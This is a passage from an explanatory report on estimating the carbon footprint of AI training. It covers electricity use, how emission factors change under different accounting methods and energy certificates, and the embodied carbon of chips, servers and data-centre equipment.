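| Average load | × about 3/4 | Typical share of peak power in training |

The last step corrects for rated power and agrees with the 76% that Newkirk and colleagues measured. The factor for other equipment is higher than the 1.74 in the Olmo 3 formula. Using 1.74 would lower the result to about 270 GWh. The chip-hours are a larger source of doubt because they rest on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. Epoch AI estimates that the natural gas that supplied the site emitted about 154,000 tonnes of CO2e.

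Newer runs are probably larger. Epoch AI's table of training power lists 19 MW for GPT-4 in 2023, 22 MW for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 and 110 MW for Grok 3 in early 2025. In August 2025, S&P Global reported a figure of 100 to 150 MW for frontier runs from a study by the electricity research institute EPRI. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If that pace has held, the largest runs at the end of 2026 draw roughly 250 to 380 MW, and three months at that power would use 550 to 820 GWh. This is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030.

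All these figures concern final runs. An accountant can estimate the electricity used by whole projects from a company's total computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI reported about 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and in 2025 it used roughly half for research and training. Its capacity therefore averaged around 1.2 GW over the year, with about 0.6 GW used for research and training. At three-quarters of that power, research and training would use about 4,000 GWh in a year.

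Final runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If they took the same share of this electricity, they used about 400 GWh, which is the same order of magnitude as the estimate for Grok 4. That would leave about 3,600 GWh for experiments, data generation and other research, nearly 300 times the electricity of the whole Olmo 3 project. The calculation is crude because it uses a share of spending as a share of electricity, and the capacity figures may or may not include cooling.

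## Converting electricity into emissions

The accountant next multiplies the electricity by its carbon intensity, or emission factor, measured here in kilograms of CO2e per MWh. This step changes the ratio of embodied to operational carbon more than any other, because the factor depends on location and accounting method. David Patterson, a Google engineer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, compares two locations in a blog post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. A megawatt-hour, he writes, causes about 840 kg in West Virginia, which burns coal, and 80 kg in Seattle, which has hydroelectric dams. Companies can also use different factors for the same electricity, depending on how they count the clean energy they buy.

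### Three factors for one megawatt-hour

Under location-based accounting, a company uses its local grid's average emissions factor for the year, regardless of its clean-energy purchases. Under market-based accounting, it counts the emissions of the plants it buys power from, so each MWh of wind or solar power it buys cancels the emissions of one MWh it uses, even if the plant is elsewhere on the same continent and generates the power at a different time of the year. Hourly matched accounting credits clean energy only if the plant delivers it to the company's local grid in the same hour the company uses it.

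Suppose a data centre uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day, on a grid that emits an average of 400 kg per MWh. Its owner buys the whole output of a nearby solar farm, which generates 300 MWh an hour for eight hours, also 2,400 MWh a day. The location-based total is 960 tonnes a day. The market-based total is zero, because purchases equal consumption. Under hourly matching, the total is 640 tonnes, because the solar farm covers only the 800 MWh that the data centre uses in those eight hours, leaving 1,600 MWh uncovered. The farm's surplus daytime power goes to other users, so it can't be counted against the data centre's use at night.

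Patterson gives Google's 2023 emission factors under all three methods. The table applies them to one MWh and to 12,300 MWh, about what Olmo 3 used. It also includes an invented figure of 60 kg of embodied carbon per MWh to show how the choice of method changes the embodied share.

| Method | kg CO2e per MWh | Tonnes for 12,300 MWh | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 366 | 4,500 | 14% |
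| Market-based | 135 | 1,660 | 31% |
| Hourly matched | 212 | 2,610 | 22% |
| Market-based, with purchases covering all use | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Google's clean energy purchases cut its emission factor by 63% under market-based accounting but by only 42% under hourly matching. The difference, 77 kg per MWh, comes from clean energy that Google bought beyond what it was using in that place or at that hour.

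The location-based factor is the safest one for comparing two training runs, because a developer can't lower it by buying clean energy. But it gives no credit to a developer who pays for a new wind farm on the same grid, while hourly matching would give some. It is also a yearly average, so it can misstate the emissions of a three-month run that takes place when the grid is much cleaner or dirtier than average.

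### Energy certificates

A registry issues one certificate for every MWh that a renewable plant generates, and the holder can claim that MWh as clean energy. Certificates can be sold with the electricity (bundled) or separately (unbundled). A buyer of unbundled certificates can keep using power from any supplier.

Suppose a data centre in Virginia buys 1,000 certificates, but no power, from a wind farm in Texas that has been running for ten years. The purchase doesn't change how much the wind farm generates or how much gas plants in Virginia burn, but it lowers the data centre's market-based emissions by 366 tonnes if its grid's emission factor is 366 kg per MWh.

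Critics say unbundled certificates barely reduce emissions. The certificates are cheap and available all over a continent at any time of the year, so they give local utilities little reason to build new plants. A long-term contract to buy power and certificates together is better because it gives the developer of a new plant a dependable income. Unbundled certificates were still the largest source of green power in 2022, but their share has been falling, and Microsoft has said it will stop buying them.

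Patterson sets figures from the *Financial Times* on the use of unbundled certificates in 2023 beside the emissions in company reports:

| Company | Unbundled certificates, share of energy | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58% | 15.7 | 2.8 | 82% |
| Microsoft | 53% | 8.1 | 0.4 | 95% |
| Apple | 9% | 1.2 | 0.003 | over 99% |
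| Google | 0% | 9.3 | 3.4 | 63% |

Amazon had the highest location-based emissions of the four, but Google had the highest market-based emissions. More recently, Computing's *Built at any cost* also found that Google had higher market-based emissions than Amazon's cloud business or Microsoft, although Google has far fewer sites. If Amazon had bought no unbundled certificates, and the electricity they covered had average emissions, its market-based figure would have been about 12 million tonnes instead of 2.8 million.

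Unbundled certificates are only part of the problem. Apple used few of them and still reported almost no market-based emissions. Google used none and reported market-based emissions 63% below its location-based figure. As the solar farm example shows, a company can also report low market-based emissions with bundled certificates, because the rules let it match purchases to consumption over a whole year.

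### Is embodied or operational carbon larger?

In 2021 Gupta and colleagues concluded from Facebook's and Google's environmental reports that most of the emissions of cloud companies come from construction, infrastructure and making hardware. A Google study co-authored by Patterson followed the company's AI chips from manufacture through use and found that operation causes 70% to 90% of their lifetime emissions. Patterson gives three reasons for the disagreement.

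One reason manufacturing makes up most of some companies' reported emissions is that market-based accounting has already subtracted most of their operational carbon. Patterson blames unbundled certificates in particular, but market-based accounting as a whole is a better explanation, at least for the 2023 figures, because Google's reported emissions fell a long way without those certificates.

A life-cycle assessment amortises the emissions from making a server over its lifetime, while a company report usually counts them all in the year of purchase. Suppose a batch of servers has 600 tonnes of embodied carbon, lasts six years and causes 400 tonnes of operational carbon a year. The life-cycle assessment would count 100 tonnes of embodied carbon a year, or 20% of the annual total. The company's report would count all 600 tonnes in the year of purchase, making the embodied share 60% that year.

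The two methods agree for a company that is not growing. If it buys one batch a year and has six in use, it reports 600 tonnes of embodied and 2,400 of operational carbon, so the embodied share is again 20%. If its purchases double every year, most of its servers are new and the reported share is about 43%. Yearly reports therefore overstate the embodied share most when companies are expanding quickly, as AI companies are now. Company reports also include emissions from offices and from making consumer devices, which are unrelated to a data centre's computers.

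The last reason, which Patterson considers smaller, is the mix of servers. Gupta and colleagues included storage and general-purpose servers, which draw less power than AI servers, so manufacturing makes up a larger share of their total emissions.

Google's method is right for a training run because a run should carry only its share of the equipment's embodied carbon. The yearly reports do record these emissions at the right time, since chip factories release them before the first run starts. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion will also become more accurate as electricity gets cleaner. Google projects that when 90% of data-centre energy is carbon-free, operation will cause only about 40% to 50% of total emissions, so embodied carbon would cause about half or more.

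Patterson works for Google, one of the companies he compares, and his preferred method, hourly matching, would probably favor Google over rivals that rely on unbundled certificates. But it would also raise Google's emissions factor from 135 to 212.

The last row of the table of Google's factors is the extreme case. Embodied carbon made up 172 of Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes, or 4%. If someone had bought certificates for all the electricity, the market-based total would have been 172 tonnes, all of it embodied, even though making the chips and generating the electricity would have emitted the same amount.

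A data centre that covers its electricity use with certificates is more like an office on a "100% renewable" tariff than a "zero-carbon" building like the one in Feist's example. The data centre and Feist's building both have an embodied share of 100%, but Feist's building uses no energy, while the data centre uses as much as it did before buying certificates. For the data centre or the office, a reader needs the tonnes of embodied carbon and the location-based emissions, because the embodied share alone doesn't show whether the power is clean or the operator bought certificates.

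### The power that US data centres use

Outsiders have also calculated data centres' emissions without relying on company reports. A Harvard team studied 403 of the largest ("hyperscale") US data centres between May 2024 and April 2025, and published its results in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. The senior author, Dominici (2026), explains in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* that no public list of these sites existed, so the team compiled one and checked each site against satellite images.

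*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) starts from each site's maximum power. In a June preprint of the study, this averaged 39.9 MW, and the team assumed that sites ran at 58% of it on average. At that rate, 403 such sites would use about 82 million MWh (82 TWh) over 8,760 hours, or one year. The team then divided each site's consumption among the power plants in its region in proportion to each plant's annual generation. This location-based accounting ignores energy certificates.

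Dominici reports emissions of about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly as much as Denmark. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, with 38% from gas and 15% from coal. Because the team could not observe each site's actual load, it repeated the calculation with lower and higher loads, which gave 68 to 99 TWh of electricity and 21 to 31 million tonnes of CO2.

The published figures work out to about 313 kg of CO2 per MWh, below the US average of about 370. The sites used only about a quarter of their electricity in regions with dirtier power than the national average. Emissions per MWh were more than twice as high in Wyoming as in Oregon.

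In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues put emissions from the same electricity much higher, at about 45 million tonnes, or 545 kg per MWh, 48% above the US average. They label some of the preprint's factors as "combustion" intensities, a term that normally means emissions divided by the output of fuel-burning plants alone. This would explain most of the change, since 54% of 545 is 294, not far from 313. Anyone who finds the claim that these data centres use unusually dirty power should check which version it comes from.

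The study can't give a factor for AI training because the team had no data on which sites trained models. It also used yearly averages and 2023 power plant data, and it covered 403 of the 675 sites the team first identified. Outside experts told the Associated Press that the results were realistic and that modelling was reasonable given how little companies disclose (WGAU, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026). On the day the study was published, the hosts of the COP31 climate talks in Turkey launched a voluntary pledge for data centres to use clean power and disclose more about their energy, water and emissions.

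Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, which also ignores certificates and uses the emissions of grid power, estimates that data centers worldwide emit at least 170 million tonnes of CO2e in 2025.

### Generating power on site

A grid average does not apply to a data centre that burns gas in its own generators. Epoch AI's figures for the final training of Grok 4, which used natural gas, imply about 497 kg of CO2e per MWh. At that rate, the run's operational carbon was about 60% higher than it would have been at the Harvard study's average of 313 kg, and the embodied share of its total was lower.

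On-site generation also changes where emissions appear in a company's accounts. Emissions from a company's own generators are Scope 1, and certificates can't reduce them because certificates apply only to purchased electricity. If another firm owns the generators and sells the power to the data centre, the emissions fall under the data centre's Scope 2.

Guidi and colleagues note that their data may not fully cover generators that bypass the grid and supply a site directly. They discuss small solar installations, whose omission can make a region look dirtier than it is. Omitting gas generators would make a region look cleaner than it is wherever the grid is cleaner than gas. The preprint has no estimate of on-site gas use, so the size of this error is unknown.

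### The revision of the Scope 2 rules

The GHG Protocol is revising its 2015 Scope 2 guidance, which lets companies match clean energy purchases to their electricity use over a whole year. It published its proposals on 20 October 2025, according to the UK's Financial Reporting Council. Market-based accounting would remain, but companies would have to match purchases hour by hour and buy from plants that can deliver to the grid they use. To make this easier, the proposals would let companies use load profiles (typical patterns of use over the day), exempt smaller organisations, make allowances for existing contracts and phase in the rules over several years.

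Nearly 1,100 participants from 56 countries responded to the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 consultation (Bassano and Crowley, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Consultation Feedback*, 2026). Of the 909 who answered on hourly matching, 70% gave it little or no support, and only 12% of companies were in favour (OneStop ESG, *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, 2026). Companies that rely on cheap certificates would have to report higher emissions under the new rules, so their opposition is weak evidence that hourly matching is a poor measure and better evidence that the rules would be costly or difficult to follow.

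The respondents also disagreed about how buying clean energy reduces emissions, according to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), a blog post from a company that trades certificates. Supporters of strict matching want companies' money to go to new plants where and when the grid most needs them.

None of the three methods measures how much a purchase or a new data centre changes total emissions. Suppose a grid averages 300 kg per MWh, but its operator meets any extra demand by running gas plants that emit 450 kg per MWh. A new data centre that uses 100 MWh would have location-based emissions of 30 tonnes but would add 45 tonnes to total emissions. Guidi and colleagues recommend the consequential method, which calculates this change, for deciding where or when to run a new data centre. The GHG Protocol is developing this kind of measure to complement companies' yearly totals.

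As of July 2026, the GHG Protocol planned a second consultation later that year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027 (Argus Media, *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026). Other organisations are already moving to hourly data. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely renewable generation matches their use each hour (Wright, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, 2026). Google is expanding its use of certificates that track clean energy by the hour (Stauffer, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, 2026). Until the new standard takes effect, a developer can report zero market-based emissions for a training run that used gas power at night, if it holds enough certificates from the same year.

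## Adding the emissions of making chips and servers

After converting a run's electricity use into emissions, the accountant adds a share of the emissions from making the equipment. Calculating that share requires the embodied carbon of each chip and its part of the server, and the fraction of the equipment's life that the run used. Published values for both figures vary by a factor of about three.

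### Where the emissions arise

Nvidia designs its chips but pays other companies to make them. In its sustainability report for fiscal year 2026, it names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers; and Hon Hai among the companies that assemble the products.

Chip factories build circuits on wafers layer by layer, using a lot of electricity and fluorinated gases. The emissions from making a chip depend on its area, how many chips turn out faulty, the local electricity supply, and how much of the gas the factory destroys before it escapes. About half of TSMC's reported emissions come from purchased electricity.

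AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. This memory is the largest source of emissions in Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which reports that making a board with eight H100 GPUs emits 1,312 kg of CO2e, or 164 kg per GPU. For the same kind of board with the newer B200, Nvidia reports 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU.

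| Part of the board | H100 (kg CO2e) | B200 (kg CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 546 | 1,123 |
| GPUs and other chips | 332 | 643 |
| Heatsinks and other cooling parts | 230 | 267 |
| Circuit boards, connectors and other parts | 84 | 109 |
| Assembly and transport of materials | 120 | 132 |
| Total | 1,312 | 2,274 |

The B200 board holds 1,440 gigabytes of memory, compared with 640 for the H100. Emissions per gigabyte fell slightly, from about 0.85 to 0.78 kg, but total memory emissions doubled.

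Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit. Manufacturers can place the parts side by side on a thin piece of connecting silicon (2.5D) or stack them (3D). *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (Watson, Singh and colleagues, 2026) models a GPU with double the compute units and memory. Its embodied emissions rose by 141% with 2.5D scaling and 89% with 3D scaling. Emissions per compute unit would rise by about 20% with 2.5D and fall by about 5% with 3D.

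The chips also need a host server, with ordinary processors, memory, a power supply and a case. Making the host can emit as much as making the AI chips. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) assessed machines built around Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A TPU v5e machine has one host tray and two trays of four TPUs. Making the host tray emitted 782 kg, and making each TPU tray emitted 747 kg.

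Transport added 471 kg per machine, or 17% of the emissions from making and moving it. Chips and circuit boards fly from Asia to the United States, while metal parts go by sea. Nvidia's figure includes only the transport of materials and parts before the finished board leaves the factory, which is under 1% of the total.

### How much embodied carbon a chip has

The Google study, which Patterson co-wrote, covers five TPU generations. The researchers used parts lists, took some trays apart to fill gaps, and entered Google's confidential chip data into a chip-factory model from the Belgian research centre imec. To estimate operational emissions, they measured the power TPU machines used in Google's data centres over a representative month and assumed a six-year life. The table gives emissions per TPU in kilograms, using location-based rates for electricity.

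| TPU | TPU | Host's share | Data centre's share | Total embodied | Six years of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i (2020) | 208 | 119 | 59 | 386 | 3,137 |
| v5e (2023) | 238 | 106 | 59 | 402 | 3,104 |
| v6e (2024) | 323 | 260 | 109 | 692 | 5,759 |
| v4 (2020) | 366 | 210 | 117 | 693 | 6,187 |
| v5p (2023) | 585 | 299 | 218 | 1,101 | 11,532 |

The embodied carbon per chip rose by 72% between the v5e and the v6e, mainly because Google tripled the host's ordinary memory to 1,536 gigabytes. The study leaves out racks, network equipment and separate storage. *Life Cycle Analysis for Emissions of Scientific Computing Centres* (2025) adds 6% to the servers' embodied carbon to account for the network. Its model estimates each chip's emissions from its area and manufacturing process.

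In *More than Carbon*, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) estimated the emissions from making an Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, by taking apart broken cards from cloud providers. They dissolved the casings of some components in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, then ground up samples of most parts to measure their metal content. Making the card emitted 127.6 kg, about 82% of it from the processor and memory. Air freight and disposal brought the total to 141 kg.

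Earlier researchers, including BLOOM's developers, had assumed 150 kg per GPU. Falk and colleagues conclude that this was reasonably accurate, although Schneider and colleagues trace the number to a source that called it an "arbitrary carbon footprint value". The agreement is also weaker than it looks because Falk and colleagues' estimate depends on the data used. When they recalculated the processor and memory with imec's data instead of their usual database, the results differed by around 50%.

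### The run's share

The formula for amortising the equipment over the work it does is:

**hardware emissions of a run = embodied carbon per chip × chip-hours ÷ (lifetime hours × utilisation)**

Utilisation here means the share of a chip's lifetime hours in which it has work, not the share of peak speed it reaches.

A GPU that runs continuously for four years provides 35,040 hours. Dividing Nvidia's 164 kg by this gives 4.7 g per GPU-hour, but Nvidia's figure leaves out the host. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) adds 1,400 kg of emissions for a host shared by four GPUs, which raises the total to 514 kg per GPU, or 14.7 g per hour. Olmo 3's flat rate of 13 g is close to this.

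The hypothetical run on 2,000 chips for 40 days takes 1.92 million GPU-hours. Its share of the emissions from making the hardware is 9 tonnes without the host server and 28 tonnes with it.

The host's share depends on how many GPUs use it. If eight GPUs shared the same 1,400 kg host, each would account for 339 kg in total, or 9.7 g per hour. The share also depends on the estimate of the host's emissions. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of reusing old GPUs, assumes only 150 kg per server for the parts that the GPUs share. The hosts in Google's study account for about 840 to 2,080 kg each, including transport, so the French figure is more plausible for a large AI server.

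The next table shows how the rate per GPU-hour changes with the assumed life and utilisation.

| Life and utilisation | GPU only, 164 kg | GPU and host, 514 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years, always in use | 3.1 g | 9.8 g |
| 4 years, always in use | 4.7 g | 14.7 g |
| 3 years, always in use | 6.2 g | 19.6 g |
| 4 years, in use 70% of the time | 6.7 g | 21.0 g |
| 3 years, in use 50% of the time | 12.5 g | 39.1 g |

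At the highest rate, the hypothetical run would carry 75 tonnes. None of the assumed hardware lifetimes is obviously wrong. Google assumes six years, and Falk and colleagues assume three. The French study spreads the emissions from making its computers over ten years, assuming that someone reuses the GPUs and memory.

Assumptions about a GPU's lifetime and utilisation can affect the result more than the measurement of its manufacturing emissions. BLOOM's developers spread 150 kg per GPU over six years at 85% utilisation, which gave 3.6 tonnes for the training run. Falk and colleagues started from a lower figure, 141 kg per GPU, but got 5.8 tonnes for the same run because they spread it over three years of constant use.

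An accountant who adjusts for utilisation must avoid counting idle time twice. If the project's chip-hours already include the hours when its reserved machines stood idle, those hours count as use in the formula. Only hours when nobody had reserved the chips should lower the utilisation.

Operators can't always raise utilisation and lifetime together. Falk and colleagues note that long periods at full power heat the chips and wear them out sooner. Lower utilisation may not prevent this wear, since a training job pushes a chip close to its thermal limit even if the chip is idle for the rest of the month.

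Keeping chips longer lowers their embodied carbon per hour of use but can raise total emissions, because newer chips use less electricity for the same work. Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *CEO-DC* that in many countries with medium- or high-carbon electricity, replacing computing equipment more than four years old could cut its projected emissions by at least 75%.

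The benefit of replacing a working chip depends on the grid, as the benefit of triple glazing does. By Google's figures, the v5e uses 2.16 kWh for every 10¹⁸ operations and the v6e uses 0.86 kWh, a saving of 1.30 kWh. Making and housing a new v6e adds 38 g for the same work. Replacing a working v5e therefore saves 476 g at Google's location-based average of 366 g per kWh, but only about 40 g at 31 g per kWh, the average for Google's cleanest regions, which is barely more than the 38 g added.

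### Emissions per calculation

Schneider and colleagues also propose a measure called compute carbon intensity (CCI), the emissions per 10¹⁸ operations (one exaFLOP) that chips actually perform. Google records each chip's operations every five minutes and divides its embodied and operational emissions by the total. A developer who knows how many FLOP a training run used can multiply that number by the CCI to estimate the run's emissions. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 314,000 exaFLOP. On the TPU v4, which has a market-based CCI of 342 g per exaFLOP, the same amount of computation would account for 107 tonnes, of which 25 are embodied.

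The result is only an estimate because CCI is an average over all of Google's work on that chip. Schneider and colleagues tested CCI on two training jobs, running each on the v5e and the v6e. For one job, emissions per training step fell by 39%, close to the 41% fall in CCI. For the other, they fell by 27%, while CCI fell by 43%. CCI also counts operations of every precision equally, as the AI Act's compute total does.

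CCI changes over time even for the same hardware. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that the v5e's CCI fell by 43% between October 2024 and January 2026, which they attribute to a 72% rise in average utilisation. An account that uses a CCI figure should therefore give the figure's date.

Nvidia publishes a similar measure for embodied carbon alone, at 0.66 g per exaFLOP for the H100 board and 0.50 g for the B200. Google's embodied figures for the v5p and v6e are 58 g and 38 g. Most of this gap comes from the method. Nvidia's numbers are consistent with a board running continuously at its advertised peak for four years, and that peak assumes the chips can skip calculations involving zeros. At 45% of the peak speed without skipping, the H100's figure would be about 2.9 g.

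Google divides emissions by the work its chips actually did, which implies that the v5p ran at about a fifth of its peak speed. It also includes the host, transport and data centre. Nvidia's comparison of its own two boards is still useful because Nvidia calculated both the same way. Making the B200 board emits 73% more, but this works out to 24% less per operation at peak speed.

### Why the figures are uncertain

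Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues note that Intel, Nvidia and AMD rarely report embodied carbon for individual devices, and in the 2026 fiscal year Nvidia published summaries for only two boards. Meta (2025) says that complex supply chains and limited supplier data make it difficult to calculate precise footprints for its servers.

Commercial secrecy explains some of the missing data, but it isn't a good reason to withhold total emissions. Google published the manufacturing emissions of five TPUs without disclosing the silicon area of three of them. Schneider and colleagues point out that such a total does not necessarily reveal a chip's design. A manufacturer's environmental product declaration for concrete similarly gives the emissions without the full recipe.

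Researchers fill gaps with databases of typical emissions, but Falk and colleagues found that these databases differ. Estimates for whole servers vary even more. Schneider and colleagues cite a review of six public assessments that ranged from 423 to 15,593 kg. Some of that range comes from real differences between servers, and some from differences in method.

Nvidia's summaries are better than a generic estimate because an outside reviewer checked them against the ISO standard for product footprints. But they cover only the GPU board up to the factory gate, so they leave out the host server, delivery and disposal. Nvidia collected suppliers' data for parts that make up more than 92% of the H100 board's weight, but weight is a poor guide to emissions because memory chips, the largest source, weigh little compared with metal heatsinks. The summary's list of parts with supplier data does not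 name memory, though memory may fall under "key ICs".

Some buyers of chips and servers are building their own methods for measuring embodied carbon. *How Microsoft is advancing embodied carbon measurement at scale for Azure hardware* (Frost, Sousa and Aspauza, 2026) describes one that combines life-cycle assessment with detailed product data and AI tools. Meta is sharing its method with a group that is working on a product category rule at the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware.

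### Is manufacturing becoming a larger share?

Forecasts that embodied carbon will make up a larger share of AI's emissions depend mostly on electricity becoming cleaner. *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a report by the insurer Allianz, projects that the share will approach 50% by 2030 if the power sector cuts its emissions quickly.

Google projects that operation could fall to 40% or 50% of total emissions, based on calculations for the TPU v6e. The 40% figure applies if only the data centres use 90% clean power. Six years of electricity would then emit about 509 kg per chip, compared with 692 kg of embodied carbon. The 50% figure applies if the factories also use 90% clean power. This would cut manufacturing emissions by 47% if half of them come from electricity.

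Embodied carbon's share of lifetime emissions has not clearly risen across Google's chips so far. Based on the figures in the TPU table, it is 9% to 11% for each chip at location-based rates. Huang and Patterson put it at 8% for Ironwood, the TPU generation after the v6e, or 23% with market-based accounting. Making newer chips causes more emissions, but the chips also use more power.

Total manufacturing emissions are growing quickly. According to Greenpeace East Asia's *NVIDIA's FY2026 Sustainability Report Reveals Scope 3 Emissions Have Nearly Tripled*, Nvidia's Scope 3 emissions rose from 3.6 million tonnes in fiscal year 2024 to 10.7 million in fiscal year 2026, mostly because of production at its suppliers. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because for 2026 Nvidia used suppliers' data for key components instead of estimating all its purchases from spending. The rise also doesn't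 show that manufacturing makes up a larger share of total emissions, since running the new chips uses electricity too.

TechInsights, a research company, forecasts in *The AI Carbon Challenge* (2025) that making AI GPUs will cause 8.7% of the semiconductor industry's emissions by 2030. Greenpeace East Asia found that only about 24% of the electricity used by Nvidia's top 20 suppliers in East Asia was renewable, so switching to more renewable electricity could cut those emissions substantially.

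Manufacturing looks even smaller when measured in energy. Making and moving one v6e with its share of the host emits 583 kg. Assuming that half of this came from electricity and that the factories' grids emitted 0.5 kg per kWh, production took about 580 kWh. That is roughly 4% of the 15,700 kWh or so that the chip, its host share and the cooling use over six years. If all 583 kg came from electricity, the figure would be about 7%. This estimate leaves out fuel burned directly in making metals and chemicals.

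### What carbon leaves out

Falk and colleagues assessed 16 kinds of environmental impact, from climate change to water use. They applied the results to GPT-4, using an unofficial estimate that its training took 57 million A100 GPU-hours in Iowa. Manufacturing caused less than 3% of the climate impact, but 94% of the cancer-related toxicity, 81% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water, and 71% of the depletion of minerals and metals.

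The heatsink, a block that carries heat away from the chip, is 98% copper by weight. Making it causes about 4% of the card's manufacturing emissions, but 91% of the cancer-related toxicity and 80% of the mineral and metal depletion. A designer who looked only at carbon would focus on the processor and memory and largely ignore the heatsink.

The figures for these other impacts are less reliable. When Falk and colleagues replaced database values with their own measurements of the metals, the estimated carbon footprint rose by under 2%, but the estimated depletion of minerals and metals rose by about 33%. Their data on disposal leave out illegal dumping. The toxicity score estimates extra cases of disease across the whole world population, so it can't show which communities near mines or chip factories would be affected. Location also matters for water, since chip factories use a lot of it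 and many are in drought-prone places, including Taiwan.

A combined score for AI hardware, like the Dutch one for building materials, would reflect the impact of copper, which adds little to a carbon total. But the score would depend heavily on how the regulator priced toxicity, one of the least certain results in the assessment.

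## Adding the data centre: building, cooling and power equipment

The last part of a run's embodied carbon is its share of the data centre's. Unlike an office, a data centre has most of its embodied carbon in its power and cooling equipment, much of which operators replace during the building's life.

### Concrete, cooling plant and electrical gear

Lin, Bunger and Avelar, in *Quantifying Data Center Scope 3 GHG Emissions to Prioritize Reduction Efforts*, modelled a hypothetical American data centre with room for 1 MW of computers. They work for Schneider Electric, which sells power and cooling equipment, and they took most of their 2023 figures from manufacturers' product declarations. The table shows emissions per megawatt at opening, excluding the computers. The last column divides each figure by the life they assume for the item.

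| Part | Tonnes of CO2e per MW | Life (years) | Tonnes per MW per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building shell | 275 | 50 | 5.5 |
| Chillers | 318 | 20 | 15.9 |
| Air handlers, pumps and pipes | 307 | 20 | 15.4 |
| Switchgear and power distribution | 342 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Transformers | 73 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Backup generators | 51 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Uninterruptible power supply | 107 | 12 | 8.9 |
| Batteries | 35 | 4 | 8.8 |
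| Racks, cabling, raised floor and other | 324 | 15 | 21.6 |
| Total | about 1,830 | – | about 98 |

Cooling and electrical equipment each account for about a third of the total embodied carbon, and the shell accounts for 15%, nearly all of it from concrete. If the grid fails, batteries power the computers for five minutes until the diesel generators take over. The first set of batteries adds little to the total, but the operator buys four sets in 15 years, and their embodied carbon per year of use is higher than the shell's.

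A longer-lasting backup power system could reduce a data centre's carbon footprint. Schneider Electric found only slightly lower emissions for lithium-ion batteries than for lead-acid ones. *Using whole life carbon assessment to optimise design for data centres* (Huang and Wong, 2023) describes a project by the engineering firm Cundall that compared a battery system with one that stores energy in spinning flywheels. Over 25 years, the flywheel system's footprint was about 54% smaller, assuming recyclers could recover all its major components.

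### How other assessments compare

Several engineering firms have assessed the embodied carbon of data centres for clients and published averages or single examples. They agree that the equipment accounts for more of it than the structure does, but differ on how much more.

A chapter by the engineering firm Arup in Environment Analyst's *Delivering Sustainable Data Centres* (2025) puts mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems at 70% of upfront embodied carbon on average and 88% over 60 years. Arup's separate page, *Circular thinking for data centers*, gives 88% as a maximum. *Developing sustainable data centres* (Ansett, 2025), a guide from the consultancy Ramboll, reports one project with 3.6 MW of computers.

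The Materials and Embodied Carbon Leaders' Alliance (MECLA), an Australian industry group, launched a report on data centres in April 2026. According to *The true carbon cost of data centres* in HVAC&R News, MECLA found that building services make up about 14% of upfront embodied carbon in most buildings, but as much as 60% in data centres and as much as 90% over a data centre's whole life.

| Assessment | What it covers | Equipment's share at opening | Equipment's share over the life |
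|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 MW model, with racks and cabling, 15 years | 85% | 87% |
| Arup | Average of its own assessments, 60 years | 70% | 88% |
| Ansett | One project, without computers | about 60% | Higher, no figure |
| MECLA | Data centres in general | up to 60% | up to 90% |

Some of the spread comes from the buildings. Ansett notes that multistorey data centres need heavy floors to carry the computers, and structure, foundations and façade made up about 41% of the Ramboll example. Lin and colleagues used a light shell and counted cabling and raised floors as equipment.

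Arup's two percentages also show how much replacement adds. The structure is 30% of upfront emissions and 12% of the 60-year total. If it is never replaced, the 60-year total is 30 ÷ 12, or 2.5 times the upfront figure. Over Lin's 15 years, the total is 1.1 times upfront emissions.

The equipment data are poor because product declarations are scarce for machines assembled from many parts and, according to MECLA, product designs often change faster than the databases assessors use. Arup compared declarations with TM65, a simplified British method, and found that the basic version of TM65 gave results 36% higher on average. Arup still considers the simplified figures good enough to find the largest sources of emissions, which seems right, but a 36% gap is too wide for a legal limit.

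MECLA found that early choices about cooling, spare power capacity and generators fix a site's emissions for decades, and that developers often make them before anyone has calculated the carbon. Cooling without water usually needs more chillers, coils and pipes, which raises both embodied carbon and electricity use, while evaporative cooling needs less equipment but more water.

### Fossil and renewable power

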